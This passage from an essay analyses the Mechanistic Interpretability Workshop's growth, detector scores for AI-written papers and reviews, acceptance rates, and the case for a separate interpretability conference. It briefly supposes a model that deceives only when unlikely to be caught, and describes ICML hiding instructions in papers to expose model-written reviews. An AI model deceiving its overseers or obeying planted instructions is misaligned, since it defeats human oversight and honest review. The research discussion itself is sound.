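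Five papers are too few to support much more than that. If 14% of the workshop's papers had been safety-related and the judges had ignored the subject, the chance of no safety papers among the five would have been

0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47

Even if a third of the papers had been safety-related, the chance of this result would still have been about 13%. The result counts against the idea that most of the best work was directly about safety, but it doesn't show that the MI Workshop rewarded less safety work than BlackboxNLP. The two counts also come from different years, and judges could only choose from the papers submitted.

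A more basic difficulty is that the rule counts the problems authors name and ignores their motives. Many MI researchers took up the subject because they worried about advanced AI. Someone who tests sparse autoencoders on chess may hope they will one day help detect deception, and would reasonably call this safety research. A much larger share of the MI Workshop would qualify by that standard, but almost any progress in understanding networks would qualify too. The narrower rule is more useful for comparing venues because anyone can check whether a paper meets it.

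### The pragmatic and ambitious views

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 MI Workshop around a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. On the pragmatic view, people should judge interpretability research by how much it helps with present problems. On the ambitious view, a full understanding of neural networks is worth pursuing for itself, even if early results have no use. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno don't argue for either view in their summary, but the organisers of the first workshop had already raised some of the main arguments for both.

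The pragmatic argument starts from how easily researchers can fool themselves. In their 2024 call, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop acknowledged the criticism that the field relied on "cherry-picked, toy tasks" and asked whether researchers could check their understanding by doing something useful with it. If a researcher claims to have found the cause of sycophancy, a sceptic can ask her to reduce the model's sycophancy and can measure the result without accepting her theory.

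A 2025 BlackboxNLP paper shows the value of such tests. Xie and colleagues re-examined a promising technique for making a model answer in the right language by altering certain neurons. They used more realistic conditions, with prompts that stated the language and models trained to follow instructions. On average, the technique reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83% and improved performance by 0.1%. They found that the neurons affected the text's meaning as well as its language, which made it hard to change one without the other.

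The 2024 organisers described the field's aim as reverse engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms people can understand, and called this "an ambitious goal". The argument for pursuing it is that a fix can work without anyone knowing why, and then fail when conditions change. Someone who understood the mechanisms could predict failures that no one had thought to test for.

Another 2025 BlackboxNLP paper gives a small example. Baeumel and colleagues studied how language models add numbers. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to choose the first digit before it has worked out the rest, so it needs to guess whether there will be a carry. They found that the models look only one digit ahead:

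1. For 245 + 371, the hundreds add up to 5. The next digits, 4 and 7, add up to 11, so there is a carry and the answer starts with 6. One digit of lookahead is enough.
2. For 245 + 356, the next digits are 4 and 5, which add up to 9. Whether there is a carry now depends on the last digits, 5 and 6. They add up to 11, so the correct answer is 601, but a model looking one digit ahead can't tell whether to start with 5 or 6.

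The models failed on exactly the sums where looking one digit ahead isn't enough. This explanation identifies which sums they get wrong, whereas accuracy scores would show only that they sometimes make mistakes.

A pragmatist could reply that an engineer would give the model a calculator. Addition is also a tiny part of what a language model does, and explaining the rest this way would take an enormous amount of work. The 2024 organisers themselves worried about the field's dependence on "slow, subjective and expensive human labor". If researchers can't automate most of that work, a full understanding may come long after people needed it, or not at all.

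Researchers can hold either view whether or not they work on safety. Lucchetti and Guha, for example, used steering to correct a model's mistakes about types in computer code, and it worked better than giving the model examples in the prompt. This practical success has little to do with safety. Someone else could pursue a complete theory of neural networks entirely out of concern about AI.

The pragmatic view seems stronger when researchers can measure the problem, because a failed test is hard to dismiss, but the ambitious view is more persuasive for problems that are hard to observe. If a model deceived people only when it was unlikely to be caught, researchers would have few real examples to test a detector on. They could deliberately train a model to deceive and see which methods expose it, but a method that works on that model might still miss deception that arose in some other way.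 The jailbreak probes had much the same weakness, because they did well only on the kinds of attack they were trained on.

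## What happened when submissions outgrew the workshop?

The third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 801 submissions and had room for about 200 posters. Its programme chairs read hundreds of the abstracts and, despite knowing the subject well, often read one three times without understanding its claims. Reviewers complained about spending time on papers that seemed to have taken very little effort.

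The chairs suspected that language models had written a lot of this text. They ran every paper and review from all three editions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

### How the detector scores a paper

The chairs took their method from NeurIPS (2026), whose position-paper track had used the same program to enforce a rule against AI-written papers. It works like this:

1. Split the paper into chunks, by default of about 250 to 350 words.
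2. Estimate the probability that each chunk contains AI-generated text, and flag the chunk if this is above 0.75.
3. Work out the percentage of chunks with a flag. This is the paper's score.

A 3,000-word paper has about ten chunks. If a model wrote the introduction and the review of earlier work, and these fill three chunks, the paper should score about 30%. A score of 100% doesn't mean that a model wrote every word, because the program can flag a chunk that a person partly wrote.

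The scores depend heavily on chunk size. When the chairs of the NeurIPS track used chunks of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of that fall occurred because the program missed more AI text in short passages. The average score for ten papers written by ChatGPT also fell, from 100% to 91%.

False alarms seem to be rare. NeurIPS cites audits that put them below 0.1%. The track's chairs scored 159 papers from the 2022 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, all written before ChatGPT came out, and none scored 50% or more. They also tried the program on ten short passages by people. It didn't flag passages that a model had only proofread or lightly edited, or ones where a model had written the last fifth or less. That second test was small, though, and Pangram's chief executive donated the credits for the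 workshop's analysis, so the company had an interest in the study.

A bigger limitation is that the program measures only the writing. A researcher whose first language isn't English might spend six months on experiments, write a draft and ask a model to rewrite it. Another might let an AI agent choose the question and run the experiments, then write the paper herself. The program could flag all of the first paper and pass the second. The workshop's chairs acknowledged that their scores describe the writing and don't directly show how much AI the authors used in the research.

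### Who wrote the extra papers?

Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 190), which accounts for roughly 27% of the total increase. The share of submissions from people who were first author on several rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Papers in both groups had more AI-generated text than average.

AI agents probably made some of these papers possible. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) describes giving a coding agent a few earlier papers and a general outline of how research is done. The agent could then produce a plausible submission after a few hours of computing. In his judgement, such papers are good enough for a workshop.

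A paper with a single author may still be careful work. Many people in mechanistic interpretability work independently or are just starting out, and an agent can now do programming that once required a collaborator. The trend also extends beyond this workshop. Single-author papers at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) reportedly increased 13-fold in one year.

The workshop grew mainly because more people submitted papers. In 2024, people who were first author on more than one submission accounted for about 9 of the 143 submissions, so the workshop had about 137 different first authors. In 2026, such repeat authors accounted for about 152 of the 801. If nobody was first author on more than six papers, those 152 came from about 25 to 76 people, and the workshop had about 675 to 725 first authors in all. That is around five times as many as in 2024, while submissions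 rose 5.6-fold.

So the growth came mostly from more people submitting, and only a little from the same people submitting more papers. The increase in submitters is better evidence of wider interest than the submission total, though an agent may have done much of the work for some of them.

### How AI-written papers fared

Before reviewing began, the chairs automatically checked for abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily AI-generated and for references to papers that don't exist. One of the chairs then looked at each suspect paper. They desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions (7%), all for an incomprehensible abstract or blatantly invented references, and none for heavy use of AI alone.

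Over 90% of the spotlights, the papers the workshop singled out as its best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-generated. Lower-ranked groups of papers tended to contain more AI-generated text, and the rejected and desk-rejected papers contained the most.

This result is partly circular for the desk-rejected papers, because the chairs had used the detector to find candidates for desk rejection. For the rest, the cause isn't clear. Reviewers may have marked papers down because the style annoyed them, or careful researchers may prefer to write their own papers. The result suggests that reviewers still did reasonably well at identifying the best papers, since very few heavily AI-written papers became spotlights.

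The reviews had also changed. In 2024 almost all of them appeared to be human-written. By 2026 Pangram flagged at least one chunk as AI-generated in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% of the reviews throughout. The share was similar at ICLR 2026, a much larger conference. According to daily.dev's summary of a report in *Nature*, Pangram's makers scanned 75,800 ICLR reviews and classed 21% as fully AI-generated, compared with only 1% of the papers.

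AI-written reviews also gave AI-written papers higher scores than human-written reviews did. The chairs compared only papers and reviews that the detector could classify confidently. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. The AI-written reviews might have gone to better papers, so the chairs also looked at 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received both kinds of review. On average, the AI-written review scored the same paper 1.38 points higher.

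If one of a paper's three reviews came from a model, a gap of that size would raise the paper's average score by 0.46 points, which could matter for a borderline paper. However, 24 papers is a small sample. Models may give higher scores to this sort of prose, or to papers in general. A reviewer who uses a model to write the review also might not have read the paper closely anyway.

### How many papers did the workshop accept?

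Public posts said that the workshop accepted under 200 of about 800 papers in 2026, or less than 25%, but one reply put the rate at 44%. ICML (2026) reports that the main conference accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions (26.6%), so the workshop was harder to get into than the main conference if the lower figure is right.

The virtual posters probably explain the difference, since the chairs used them for papers that met their standard but didn't fit in the room. If the chairs accepted 44% of all 801 submissions, they accepted about 350 papers, with roughly 200 in the room and 150 as virtual posters. If the 44% applies only to papers that weren't desk-rejected, the total would be about 325, with about 125 as virtual posters. Both estimates are plausible, and only a count of the virtual posters would show which is right.

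| What the rate covers | Accepted | Submissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI Workshop 2024 | 93 | 143 | 65% |
| MI Workshop 2026, posters in the room | about 200 | 801 | 25% |
| The same, without desk rejections | about 200 | 742 | 27% |
| MI Workshop 2026, with virtual posters, if 44% is right | about 350 | 801 | 44% |
| ICML 2026, official figures | 6,552 | 24,661 | 26.6% |
| ICML 2026, with a higher count of submissions | 6,552 | over 33,000 | under 20% |

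The higher count for ICML, from the blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, may include papers that authors withdrew or never completed. By that count, even a place in the workshop's room was easier to get than one in the main conference.

The comparison with ICML is misleading in any case, because the size of the room determined the 25% figure. A larger room would have raised it without any change in the papers. The 44% figure, if correct, better reflects how many papers the organisers thought good enough. It is well below the 65% of 2024 but still far above the rate at ICML.

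The two kinds of acceptance differed greatly for authors, because someone with a virtual poster misses most of the conversations in the room.

### What submissions still measure

Submission totals used to be a fair measure of interest because a paper took weeks or months of work, but some papers now take less. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also accepted papers from other venues, so one study could be counted in several totals.

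Interest did grow, though. Even without single-author papers, some of which were good, submissions rose from about 130 in 2024 to about 610 in 2026, a 4.7-fold increase. Growth at ICML would explain an increase of about twofold to fourfold. Co-authors can use agents too, so excluding single-author papers doesn't remove every paper that wouldn't exist without AI.

The growth in accepted papers is less striking. If the workshop accepted about 350 papers in 2026, that was 3.8 times as many as in 2024, which is still fast, but ICML's growth could explain it. The number of papers that reviewers considered good enough may therefore have risen no faster than machine learning as a whole, although the 2026 chairs may have applied a stricter standard.

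For future editions, it would be more useful to count different authors, or people who submit good papers in more than one year, because both numbers are harder to inflate than total submissions.

### Should interpretability have its own conference?

The acceptance figures started a public debate over whether interpretability should have its own conference. The first argument for one is the lack of space. If submissions doubled twice more, the workshop would receive about 3,200, roughly as many as ICLR did in 2022. Even if it accepted only 25% of them, it would need room for 800 posters.

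The workshop's scope had also widened, but it still met for one day. A conference could give each kind of work its own session. It could also publish proceedings, which would help authors whose papers are too specialised for ICML's reviewers, and it wouldn't have to compete for a place every year.

A separate conference might also bring interpretability researchers closer together. The attendees of BlackboxNLP, the MI Workshop and the meetings on explainable AI still overlap only partly, and many of them would have a reason to attend a conference that covered all their work.

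The argument against a separate conference is mostly that it would attract fewer researchers from outside the field. Someone who trains image models can visit an interpretability workshop for an hour between other meetings, but probably wouldn't fly to another city for an interpretability conference. The main conferences also publish a good deal of interpretability research already, and researchers would probably keep sending their best work there, at least until the new conference had a reputation of its own.

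A new conference wouldn't get rid of AI-written papers either. It might attract more of them, because a paper in published proceedings is worth more to someone who wants a longer list of publications. But authors couldn't submit the same paper to several places at once, which might discourage some of them.

ICML, a large conference, has similar trouble with reviews. In 2026 it assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI, then hid instructions in the papers so that a model reading them would put telltale phrases in its review. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that ICML caught about 2% of authors this way and rejected their papers. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* puts the numbers at about 800 reviews and 500 rejected papers. It argues that the committee spent a great deal of human effort on a system that was already meaningless, and expects reviewers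 to check for hidden text the following year.

Other ways of handling the growth in submissions take fewer resources. TMLR is introducing a yearly submission limit for each author, and a paper counts less toward each author's limit when it has more authors. Someone who writes only single-author papers can submit two a year, while someone whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine. Active reviewers get twice the limit. The workshop's chairs suggested publishing the names on all submissions after review, including rejected ones, so that careless authors would risk their reputations. ICLR already does this and is still growing fast, so the practice clearly doesn't keep numbers low, though it may improve what people submit.

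The lack of space seems a good reason to change something, but the case for a new conference is weaker. It depends on how many of the 801 submissions deserved an audience, and the best available guess is fewer than half.

### Two workshops that became conferences

Supporters of separation can point to ICLR as a precedent. Deep learning researchers used to meet at workshops at NIPS, and in 2013 Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun launched ICLR as a separate conference.

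Deep learning researchers lost little contact with other researchers by separating, because the others took up deep learning too. It became the standard way to build machine learning systems, and papers on it soon filled ICML and NeurIPS as well. Interpretability is unlikely to follow the same path. Almost everyone who builds a language model needs deep learning, but many can do their jobs without knowing what the model's attention heads do.

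Fairness research is a closer parallel. A workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) first met at NIPS in 2014. In February 2018, a separate conference on the same themes met in New York. It later became part of the Association for Computing Machinery and took the name FAccT.

FAccT has remained fairly small. The NeurIPS chairs tested 204 of FAccT's accepted papers from 2025, which may not be all of them, while ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026.

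Fairness researchers had a reason to leave machine learning conferences because they wanted to work with lawyers and social scientists, who had little cause to attend. Interpretability researchers mostly lack that reason, since most of the outsiders they might want to reach, such as people who train large models, are already at ICML and NeurIPS. The case for a separate conference would be stronger if it were aimed at neuroscientists or psychologists.

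Fairness also seems to have kept its place at the main conferences after the split. Eight years after the first separate conference, ICML still lists fairness among its topics, next to interpretability. Authors can therefore submit to either a specialist conference or a main one. ICML's list doesn't show how often fairness researchers now talk to other machine learning researchers, which is harder to measure.

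### The New England meeting

Mechanistic interpretability already has an independent meeting on a smaller scale. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) announced a one-day event for researchers in the region. It took place at Northeastern University in Boston on 19 August 2024, about three weeks after the first MI Workshop in Vienna. The senior organisers were David Bau, who had spoken at the Vienna workshop, and Max Tegmark, who had helped organise it. Four students worked with them.

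Authors could submit to NEMI with an abstract of up to 500 words instead of a paper, and the work could be unfinished or already published. The organisers particularly encouraged graduate students at universities in the region to take part. Someone in Boston could present a poster for a bus fare, without paying for the flight, hotel and ICML ticket that presenting it in Vienna would have required.

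The second meeting, NEMI (2025), had 75 posters in two sessions, more than a third of the number that would fit in the workshop's room in Seoul. Nearly all were about interpretability, and they covered models of language, images, music and proteins. The presenters included Andrew Lee, later one of the MI Workshop's programme chairs, and Dana Arad, an organiser of BlackboxNLP. An independent meeting can also include people with a record in other fields, such as Nir Shavit, a computer scientist better known for his work on parallel computing, though he was already doing interpretability research when he presented.

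Regional meetings like this could take some of the pressure off the MI Workshop. A student whose paper would only have been a virtual poster in Seoul might get more useful comments at a meeting near home. But NEMI doesn't formally publish papers, and it depends on several strong research groups being nearby. NEMI shows that people will come to an interpretability meeting without a large conference attached, at least if they live nearby, though a standalone international conference would be a much bigger risk.

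### What separation would cost in contact

ICML had 20,456 in-person attendees when it opened in July 2026, and those with a workshop ticket could easily wander into the MI Workshop. To attend a separate conference, people would have to decide months earlier that interpretability was worth a trip.

How many outsiders a separate conference would lose depends on how many people from other fields attend the workshop, and no one seems to have counted them. Suppose 600 people attend, as reportedly happened at NeurIPS 2025, and one in ten works in another field. If a quarter of those 60 would travel to a separate conference, separation would lose 45 outsiders a year. It might also give 150 authors an in-person poster instead of a virtual one. If half the audience came from other fields and a quarter of them would still travel, separation would lose 225 outsiders. These shares are invented, but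 they show why the argument is hard to settle without asking attendees what they work on.

The answer also depends on what the workshop is for. Someone who mainly wants interpretability researchers to meet each other might accept the first of these trade-offs, but someone who wants to win over the rest of machine learning probably wouldn't, because a separate conference is most likely to lose outsiders who drop in on a whim.

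Being at ICML doesn't guarantee much contact, either. ICML held 44 workshops over two days, so anyone who visited this one missed around twenty others. For the first time, general registration also sold out before the conference, so some people who wanted to come only for the workshop, both specialists and curious outsiders, may have been unable to buy a ticket.

Interpretability researchers could start a conference and keep the workshop, as fairness researchers did. The FAT/ML workshop met at ICML in Stockholm in July 2018, five months after the first separate fairness conference. An interpretability conference could take full papers, with a smaller workshop at ICML or NeurIPS mainly for people from other fields. That would preserve most of the contact with those fields, but volunteers would have to run both events.
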